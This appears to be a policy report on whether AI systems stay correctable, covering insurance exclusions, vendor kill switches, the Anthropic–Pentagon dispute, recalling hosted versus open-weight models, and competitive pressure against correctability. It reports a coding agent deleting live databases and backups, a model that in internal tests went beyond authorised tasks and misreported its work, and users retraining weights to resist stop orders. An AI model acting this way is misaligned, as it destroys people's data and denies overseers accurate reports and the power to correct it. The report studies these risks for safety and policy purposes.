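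Much of the American insurance market uses standard policy wording from an organisation called ISO. In January 2026, ISO published optional AI exclusions for general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. The definition of generative AI, quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, applies to any trained system that can create content or responses, including code. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI by anyone.

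Neither wording depends on whether a person approved the AI's action, so a firm that reviews everything its agent does could lose the same cover as one that reviews nothing.

An insurance exclusion can still increase demand for control because it leaves more of the loss with the firm. If insurance pays 40 of the 50 lost to a bad action in the worked example, the firm is like one whose mistakes fall mostly on strangers, and it doesn't ask the reviewer even when the reviewer stops 89% of bad actions. Without insurance, it would ask. An insurer could get the same result while keeping the cover if it reduced the premium by the amount that asking saves it in claims, 0.1 × 40 × 0.89 = 3.56 per action.

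To do that, an insurer would need to know how much each control reduces losses. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that there is relatively little claims data on AI-driven losses, which makes the risk hard to price. Firms must also notice that they have lost cover. Erin Kenneally argues in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that many firms haven't noticed, though her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers and benefits from the concern. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warns in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

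Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, although a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). But these policies are usually designed for losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted live databases and their backups in nine seconds, using access the company had given it. Such a loss may not be covered, because it involved no attacker or stolen password.

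A firm in that position has good reason to restrict its agent's access and keep backups out of reach. It has less reason to worry about other people's systems. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) suggests that if an agent breaks into another company, the victim's own cyber insurance may well pay. The operator may have no cover for its own liability, which would encourage caution, but only if the victim can show that the operator is legally responsible.

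### Whose control do buyers want?

The controls at Replit, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health all protect the customer, or people the customer works with. Replit's separate databases stop an agent from wrecking its user's data, but they wouldn't stop the user from directing the agent against a stranger's data.

A model that users can control can still be unsafe for the public, as InstructGPT shows. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When asked to produce toxic text, it wrote text that was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The training that made it a better product also made it easier to misuse. Ouyang and colleagues also note that a business customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want.

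Buyers who intend to misuse a model would presumably prefer one that obeys only them. Honest buyers may also want to limit the developer's power over the model, since a developer who can retrain or disable it can disrupt their work.

Demand for obedient models could still help if willingness to accept correction is a single broad disposition, as Christiano hopes. Training a model to follow users' instructions might then also make it more willing to accept a shutdown order from its developer. InstructGPT gives this some support, because it learned to follow instructions in other languages and about computer code from very few examples. But those instructions still came from users. In the difficult case, the user wants the model to continue and the developer wants it to stop, and a model trained only to please users has no reason to side with the developer.

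Buyers might come to value the developer's power to correct a model if one fault could harm many of them at once. Infosecurity Magazine reports that some insurers exclude such events from their coverage. It cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error. Buyers without insurance for a shared fault would want the developer to fix it quickly.

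### Can buyers tell whether a model would stop?

A customer notices permission prompts on the first day, but may never find out how a model behaves in an emergency. Suppose one model always stops when ordered to and another fails to stop 1% of the time. If a customer gives each model one emergency stop order a month, the worse model has an 89% chance (0.99¹²) of obeying every order for a year. Most customers would see no difference, so a developer that spent money on the better model would struggle to charge more for it.

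Deliberate testing can show how reliably a model stops when told to. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 such tests. Independent results like theirs could let buyers compare products without waiting for an emergency, though a model might behave differently in a real one. Buyers would also need a reason to look at the results, and they have the least reason when a failed shutdown would harm someone else.

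## Why do buyers resist a switch held by the seller?

A vendor switch lets the seller disable or restrict a product after the sale. An AI developer could use one to stop a faulty model that customers are already using, which could protect the public. But it would also leave those customers dependent on the seller's goodwill, and they have sensible reasons to avoid that even if they never intend to misuse the model.

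### What the buyer risks

A switch gives the seller bargaining power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warehouse company loses $100,000 a day without its planning software and needs 30 days to install a replacement. The seller demands $500,000 that the company is sure it doesn't owe. Without a switch, the seller has to go to court. With one, it can threaten to cause a $3 million loss, so the company does better by paying. In general, if the buyer loses L a day, needs R days to replace the product and gets N days' notice, the seller can threaten a loss of

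L × max(R − N, 0).

The product could also stop at a bad time. The warehouse may lose far more from a stoppage in the week before Christmas than in an ordinary week, so a seller who wants to be paid has a reason to switch the product off then. A hospital or an army could suffer losses that no later payment would compensate for.

A government may overrule the seller. In February 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its Claude models without restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He didn't carry out the threat. But a foreign company that relies on an American model could reasonably wonder whether the same government might order the seller to cut off its access.

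An attacker who broke into the seller's systems could use the switch against every customer at once. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update accidentally crashed more than 8 million computers, which gives some idea of how much damage an attacker could do through a seller's channel to its customers. Even a buyer that protects its own network well may have no say in how the seller protects the switch.

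These objections are weaker when the buyer holds the switch. The owner of a stolen phone can usually lock or erase it from another device, which protects the owner's data and makes the phone less useful to the thief. The command normally passes through the manufacturer's servers, so the owner still has to trust the manufacturer, but the owner decides when to send it.

A switch held by the buyer is less useful for protecting strangers. If strangers bear most of the harm, as in the earlier example of the firm and its agent, the buyer may have no financial reason to use the switch.

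### What the Pentagon and Anthropic demanded

The most detailed public record of a buyer's objections comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which court papers call the Department of War. The dispute began over how the department could use Claude and only later turned to whether Anthropic could switch it off.

The department had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. By January 2026, the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, among other things, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude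 wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or compel it to cooperate.

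Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Under that ban, a company that used Claude for its customer service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor, according to the March ruling reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*.

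A few days later, Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the department's justification in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also wrote that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the restrictions.

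Anthropic may have seen allowing exceptions to a ban as a concession. But each exception would have needed the seller's approval, so an officer with minutes to act would have had to call Anthropic, with no guarantee that anyone would answer or agree.

### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The district court found that once Anthropic has supplied a model for the department's systems, it can't access, alter or shut down that model, or see what users type. The evidence came from Anthropic's own head of public sector business, but the government had a strong incentive to dispute it and offered no evidence to the contrary.

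Anthropic had other ways to influence what Claude did, and they gave it different amounts of power.

| Form of control | What Anthropic could do with Claude Gov | What protected the department |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Prohibit two uses, but neither see nor block them | Anthropic had no technical means of enforcement |
| Live monitoring | Nothing, because it couldn't see the risk scores that the system recorded | The monitor couldn't interfere with the model |
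| A replacement model | Supply one that behaved differently | The department and its cloud providers tested each model before approving it |
| Training | Make a model more likely to refuse some tasks | The same tests, which might miss a rare refusal |

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect what Anthropic considers harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov kept only a monitor that couldn't intervene. So Anthropic had given up one way to intervene while this customer was using the model, well before the dispute.

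The government changed its argument as the case went on. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government was arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, and it conceded in one filing that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

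The worry about updates has some technical merit. A model with a fault that appears once in every 10,000 prompts would pass 1,000 randomly chosen tests about 90% of the time, and a saboteur would presumably hide the fault where testers were unlikely to look. The same is true of any supplier's model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect, but argued that Anthropic in particular had lost the government's trust.

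The department's conduct makes its stated fear of sabotage hard to take at face value. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department also told the court that a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. If the department had seriously feared sabotage, it would probably have wanted to prevent that use first.

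The case is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon feared a hidden switch, and better evidence that it didn't want a supplier to restrict how it used a product. The Pentagon didn't invent its objection to such restrictions to punish Anthropic, since Hegseth had ordered on 9 January, before the dispute came to a head, that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

The case also gives other developers a reason not to build a vendor switch. Anthropic's best answer to the charge that it might disable Claude during a battle was that it had no way to do so. A developer that had kept such a power for safety reasons would have had to persuade the court that it would never misuse that power. But without a switch, Anthropic couldn't stop Claude Gov itself if it found a dangerous fault in the model. It could only warn the department and offer a replacement.

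### Why two courts disagreed

The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so two courts heard the dispute.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and punished it without giving it a chance to respond. The law behind this designation concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and in her view a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She held that Anthropic was entitled to an injunction and to have the designation set aside. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

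The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas relied more on Claude's training than on a switch. He wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

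On this reasoning, a trained refusal works rather like a switch that the seller sets in advance. It could be worse for the buyer in one way, because the seller doesn't have to decide to use it and can't call it off. Claude had refused requests from government users before. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. But the agency was using the commercial model, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or was unhappy with Anthropic's fix.

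The courts also differed over an Anthropic executive's question to a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Katsas's opinion treated the disagreement over whether the contract allowed that use as a reason for the department to doubt how Claude would perform. Lin noted that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the operation and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection.

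Katsas seems right that training can limit what a buyer does with a model, and Lin's finding that Anthropic couldn't reach a deployed model doesn't refute that. But Katsas's argument could apply to almost any model with safety training. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that Congress aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials made a related complaint in October, warning that developers may avoid safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

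More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about being associated with it before Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it at least half, and possibly all, of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep excluding Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government urged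 the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three reversals don't show how often the court lets such rulings stand, so the outcome is still quite uncertain.

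### Notice periods and limits on the grounds

A notice period removes much of the seller's bargaining power. In the warehouse example, 30 days' notice would eliminate the threatened loss, and 26 days' notice would reduce it to $400,000, which is less than the disputed bill.

The Pentagon got something like a notice period, although it ended the relationship itself. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and his department gave its staff 180 days to remove it. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help during the transition. These orders suggest losing Claude overnight would have been a serious problem, even for a buyer that said it didn't need the model.

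However, a long notice period makes the switch ineffective for safety. If a model is helping people break into computers, six months' notice allows six more months of break-ins. A contract could require long notice for disputes about money or acceptable use, and allow an immediate stop only for a narrow list of emergencies. It could also make the seller pay for wrongful stops, which would discourage it from inventing emergencies.

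Anthropic and the Pentagon never negotiated such a list, because there was no switch to limit. The closest they came was Anthropic's offer to reduce its prohibited uses to two, which the department rejected. Other buyers might accept narrow limits. The Pentagon objected to a private company having any say over military operations, while a bank or a retailer might care much more about how often the limits would affect its business. But even a narrow list doesn't settle who decides that an emergency has occurred.

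### Shared keys and independent custody

One answer is to divide control of the switch so that nobody can use it alone. The seller, the buyer and an independent custodian could each hold a digital key. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each keyholder decides independently, agrees to an unnecessary stop 5% of the time, and fails to agree to a necessary one 10% of the time.

| Who must agree | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance that a necessary stop fails |
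|---|---|---|
| The seller alone | 5% | 10% |
| The seller and the buyer | 0.25% | 19% |
| Any two of the three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Any two of the three, but the buyer always refuses | 0.25% | 19% |

Requiring any two of the three to agree looks better on both counts than a switch held by the seller. But if strangers bear the harm, the buyer may refuse every time, so a stop would need both the seller and the custodian. A necessary stop then fails almost twice as often as when the seller acts alone. Requiring the buyer's agreement would be much worse, because a stop would then be impossible.

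The calculation also assumes that the seller and the custodian are independent. A government with power over both could simply order both to comply, and both may use the same software, which would make it easier for an attacker to compromise them together. They would need separate systems and, for a foreign buyer, perhaps separate countries. They would also need to decide quickly, which is hard if the custodian has to investigate before agreeing.

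Software buyers already use a form of independent custody called escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the source code and gives it to the customer if, for example, the seller goes out of business. Escrow protects the buyer from losing the product, whereas a custodian of an AI switch would sometimes have to take the product away. There seems to be no public example of a commercial AI model with a shared or independently held switch, and neither is among the options in Lin's account of the negotiations.

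As a simpler safeguard, the Pentagon tested each new model before putting it into service. This gives the buyer a veto over changes, including those meant to make the model safer. If Anthropic trained a new version to fix a dangerous fault, the department could keep using the old one if it preferred. A custodian could stop the old model only if the department had agreed to this in advance.

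## When does a developer lose the power to recall a model?

A developer recalls a model when it withdraws, replaces or shuts down one already in use. This becomes harder as the model moves onto computers that other people control. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for every customer worldwide within about 90 minutes. It had no way to switch off Claude Gov, an older model, because of where that model ran.

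### From hosted services to open weights

| Where the model runs | Can the developer stop it? | Can the developer replace it? | Can the developer watch its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's hosted service | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud partner | Yes, with the partner's help | Yes, with the partner's help | Depends on the contract |
| Customer's own servers | Only through a built-in licence check | Only if the customer installs the new version | Only if the software reports back |
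| Isolated government network | Usually not | Only with the customer's approval | No |
| Embedded device | Only if the device connects and accepts the order | Only if the device accepts updates | Only while the device is connected |
| Open weights | No, apart from copies it hosts itself | Only by persuading users to switch | No |

With a hosted service, customers send requests over the internet and the developer's computers run the model. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, never leave the developer's control. The developer can refuse requests, swap in another model or add a filter without asking anyone. But it can't take back what the model has already produced, so a faulty program the model wrote before the recall stays faulty.

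A cloud partner sells access to the model from its own data centres, so the developer needs the partner's help to recall the model. A contract can require the partner to help, but the developer no longer fully controls the timing.

The developer loses much more control when the weights reach a customer's own servers. It can build in a licence check that stops the software when the licence ends. Without one, revoking the licence gives the developer grounds to sue but doesn't stop the software. A determined customer might also extract the weights and run them without the check, although encryption and secure hardware can make this harder.

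On an isolated network, the software can't contact the developer. A licence with a fixed expiry date would still work, but an army would be reluctant to buy a model that might expire during a war. The developer can quickly replace a model embedded in a car or a robot if the device downloads updates every night, but if the device never reconnects, the developer can only ask the owner to bring it in.

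### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected cyber defenders. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

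The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it named the models, so others could check its claim.

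The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, according to the Commerce Secretary's letter quoted by 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after an absence of about 18 days. Anthropic restored its own services first and said that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible.

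Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because Anthropic hosts Fable 5, it could apply this change to every user at once, and nobody could keep using the version from before the suspension.

The episode shows that a developer can recall a hosted model very quickly, but not that it would choose to, since Anthropic opposed this recall. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argues that one narrow way around the safeguards shouldn't be enough reason to recall a commercial model, though it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. The speed of the order also gave foreign customers a reason for distrust. In *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*,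 Martindale (2026) reports alarm among European and Canadian leaders.

### What the suspension cost customers

Some customers lost much more than others. A software project by a writer at the technology site ServeTheHome stopped completely because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at the task. RAXXO Studios reports in *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it just moved its automated work to Opus 4.8. Larger firms also had to find every internal tool that called Fable 5, including any that had switched to the newest model automatically.

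Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June, according to VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, but some American users said they hadn't received the money. The suspension also interrupted a promotional period after about three days, though it was due to run until 23 June. Anthropic first offered subscribers seven more days, and Android Authority (2026) reports that it later extended this to twelve. That brought the total to roughly the two weeks originally offered, but subscribers could now spend only half of their weekly usage limit on Fable 5.

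The new classifier caused a longer-lasting problem. Anthropic says it flags more harmless requests during routine coding. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that a group called BridgeMind repeated its coding tests after the model returned and saw the debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9. BridgeMind blamed the drop on requests going to Opus 4.8 instead. Nobody has independently verified the result.

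No estimate of customers' total losses seems to exist. Fable 5 was unusually easy to recall because it was three days old and its predecessors were still running. Withdrawing a model that customers had relied on for a year would probably have cost them much more.

### Why open weights can't be recalled

A publisher of open weights puts the model's parameters online for anyone to download. A downloaded copy works without any contact with the publisher and can be copied again. Deleting the original files stops new downloads from that page, but it doesn't affect existing copies, and anyone who has one can upload it somewhere else. The publisher usually doesn't know who has copies.

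Releasing a safer version of an open-weight model doesn't solve the problem either, because people can keep the old one. Fable 5's new classifier protects the public because every request passes through Anthropic's servers. Someone who runs open weights can leave out any separate filter and train the model further to remove its refusals. Some open licences restrict how people may use the model, but the publisher must identify violators before it can sue them.

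Partial recall may still be possible for the largest open models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights fill about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. Many users therefore have to rent access from a hosting company, and hosts could agree to withdraw a dangerous model. This would stop most casual users, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group with its own hardware.

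A developer can no longer reliably recall a model once it has released the weights. It could first offer the model as a hosted service for a few months, so that some faults appear while it can still withdraw the model. It would lose little revenue by waiting, since it would be the model's only seller during that time, but a rival that published its own weights immediately might attract the users who want open weights.

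### How far open models lag behind

The strongest open models are now good enough for this to matter commercially. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025. It says that by August 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, the latter from another Chinese company, Z.ai, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

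Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its index, which combines results from many tests, or about the difference between GPT-5 (150) and GPT-5.5 (158). Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

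The gap isn't clearly closing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes it as slightly wider than in October 2025. It also varies by task. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The four-month estimate predates both Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

If the estimate still holds, recalling a closed model because of a dangerous ability delays general access to that ability by about four months on average. After that, people can probably get something similar from a model that nobody can recall. The delay could be useful if it gives defenders time to fix vulnerable software. But there may have been no delay in the Fable 5 case. Anthropic found that other models, including Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the demonstration. Epoch AI lists the two versions before Kimi K2.7 as open, so it may be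 open too.

### What users gain from open weights

Publishers of open models usually claim four benefits:

- Price: any company with the hardware can host the model, so hosts compete and the publisher can't set the price alone.
- Privacy: a user who runs the model on their own computer needn't send their data to anyone. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help it detect misuse, and acknowledges that this puts some customers off.
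- Outside research: scientists can examine and modify the model's internals, and can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.
- Independence from a supplier: a customer with its own copy of a model wouldn't have lost it on 12 June.

These are real benefits, but two of them are hard to separate from the loss of recall. Independence means the supplier can't take the model away, even for a good reason, and privacy means the developer can't see misuse. Competition among hosts also makes a recall harder, because each host would have to cooperate. Outside research is easier to separate, because a developer could give selected scientists access to a model's internals without publishing the weights. The developer would then decide who got to study its product, though.

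### When users won't let a model go

A developer can also lose the power to recall a model that it still hosts, if too many people depend on it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after they objected. OpenAI (2026) explains that some of them needed more time to move their work, especially creative work, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that some people had become attached to the model, which was known for telling users what they wanted to hear.

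OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, about six months after its first attempt. By then, OpenAI had made the personalities of newer models more adjustable, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, or 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some were making their own replacements. The recall was also only partial, because outside developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

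OpenAI was replacing an old product, not responding to an emergency, so we can't infer that it would have restored GPT-4o if the model had been dangerous. But a fault that harms a few people slowly might be more like the GPT-4o case than the Fable 5 case. If nobody orders the developer to recall the model and many paying customers object to losing it, the developer has a commercial reason to wait.

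For businesses, the evidence of dependence is mostly indirect. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that organisations can keep some older models for a limited time if their work relies on them, which suggests that some can't switch immediately. Kim's finding that customers made most of their code changes after the old model had shut down suggests the same, though some may have put the work off. Nobody seems to have measured how long businesses need to switch without warning.

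Customers' dependence on a model can make a recall do more harm than the fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty model does $2 million of damage a day and the developer needs ten days to repair it. A recall prevents $20 million of damage. Soon after release, customers might lose $100,000 a day without the model, or $1 million in total, so the recall is worthwhile. A year later, when they depend on it more, they might lose $3 million a day, or $30 million in total, so leaving the faulty model running would do less damage.

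If customers could switch to another model within two days, they would lose only $6 million, and the recall would be worthwhile again. A tested fallback therefore greatly helps preserve the power to recall, but only if it doesn't share the fault. Mythos 5 couldn't have replaced Fable 5, because the two use the same underlying model.

### Is it enough that users can stop their own copies?

If a model stops when its user tells it to, a downloaded copy will too, because copying a model doesn't change how it responds to correction. One can therefore argue that open weights transfer the power to correct a model to the user without weakening that power. The user may also correct the model better than the developer would, since the user can see what the agent is doing and knows which files matter.

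This argument works well for accidents that harm the user, but less well for a fault that every copy shares, because each user has to hear about the fault and then act. If 100,000 people each run a copy, a warning reaches 90% of them, and 95% of those shut their copy down, 14,500 copies are still running. If the model were hosted, the developer could stop every copy without users having to do anything.

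A user's ability to stop a model doesn't protect other people when the user is the danger. Someone using an agent to break into a stranger's computer could stop it at any time but doesn't want to, and the stranger has nobody else to ask. A user who has the weights can also train the model to ignore or resist other people's orders to stop. The model then loses some of its correctability, and the publisher can't restore it.

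When a developer can no longer recall a model, the people running copies of it may still be able to correct it, but they may not know about a problem or may not want to fix it. This matters little for a weak model that can damage only its user's files. It matters much more for a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software, because the people it is most likely to harm can't switch it off.

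## Does competition between firms favour less correctable AI?

A developer that keeps a model's weights private so that it can recall the model may lose users to a rival that publishes its weights. Many researchers expect pressure like this to make AI less correctable over time. The size of the effect depends on what competition selects for and how quickly.

### Three levels of selection

Competition selects among model versions, products and firms, at very different speeds:

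- Inside a firm, developers train several versions of a model and release the one that does best in testing. This can take weeks, and the developers decide what the tests reward.
- Among products, customers choose between the models on sale, and a better one can gain many users within months.
- Among firms, those that earn or raise more money can train larger models while others fall behind. This usually takes years.

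These levels can favour opposite things. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Many customers would probably have liked that. But in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and it sometimes misreported what it had done. Selection inside the firm therefore ruled out a model that customers might have chosen.

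Testing can also push the other way, as with the factory benchmark on which a more careful model made slightly fewer right decisions.

Firms also copy each other, so a burdensome kind of deference can disappear from the market long before any firm that offered it goes out of business. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI have both built automatic reviewers that replace most permission prompts in their coding agents.

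### A race with one prize

The best-known model of competition among AI developers is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each firm has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows the firm down, so its score is

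c − s.

The firm with the highest score builds transformative AI first. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing, whichever of them caused it.

Suppose the firms know each other's capabilities and each cares only about winning without a disaster. A firm that is behind gains nothing by losing, so it will cut its safety as far as it must to win. At zero safety, its score equals its capability, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety is no greater than its lead in capability. With capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the highest safety level at which the leader can stay ahead is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

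More rivals raise the chance of disaster because the leader's advantage shrinks. If each firm's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n firms is 1/(n + 1), so the average chance of disaster is n/(n + 1). This is 67% with two firms, 75% with three and 83% with five. These percentages depend heavily on the range of capabilities. If capabilities varied much more, the leader would often be far enough ahead to be completely safe.

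The model assumes that all safety measures slow a firm down, which is only partly true of correctability. Human review and extra safety training do take time, but a willingness to accept shutdown causes almost no delay in daily use. Firms in such a race therefore have a strong reason to cut review and testing, but much less reason to remove an off-switch that already works. The model also assumes that the winner takes everything, whereas a company that releases its AI system a month late can still sell it.

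### Selection without a finish line

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) summarises, Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection applies to AI even without a single prize to compete for, because AI systems vary, people copy some more than others, and the copies keep many of the original's traits. He expects selection to favour "selfish" traits, meaning those that expand AI's influence at people's expense. A system can be selfish in this sense without wanting anything. For example, an AI might help people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, which weakens human control over them.

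One objection is that people do much of the selecting, and developers could choose models that readily stop when told to, as farmers have bred animals to be docile. But developers may find it hard to tell how a model will behave in a rare emergency, whereas a farmer can see whether a bull is docile.

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose influence through small steps, without a sudden takeover. It quotes Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell on two competitive pressures. Firms automate work to move faster, and they prefer to deal with other automated firms because those deals close sooner. If a buyer's automated purchasing agent accepts an offer within seconds, a seller that needs an hour for a manager's approval may lose the sale. Eventually, firms might be unable to stop their systems without losing too much business to competitors, even if every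 system would still obey an order to stop.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This criticism is reasonable, because accidents or a damaged economy could interrupt AI development. The scenarios seem most plausible where the harm is too gradual to interrupt it.

### Why heavy penalties can reward pretence

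People could penalise AI systems that don't behave as intended. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model what happens when people restrict the copying of systems they judge to be "self-directed", meaning systems that put their own spread ahead of human benefit. A 30% penalty means such a system makes 30% fewer copies.

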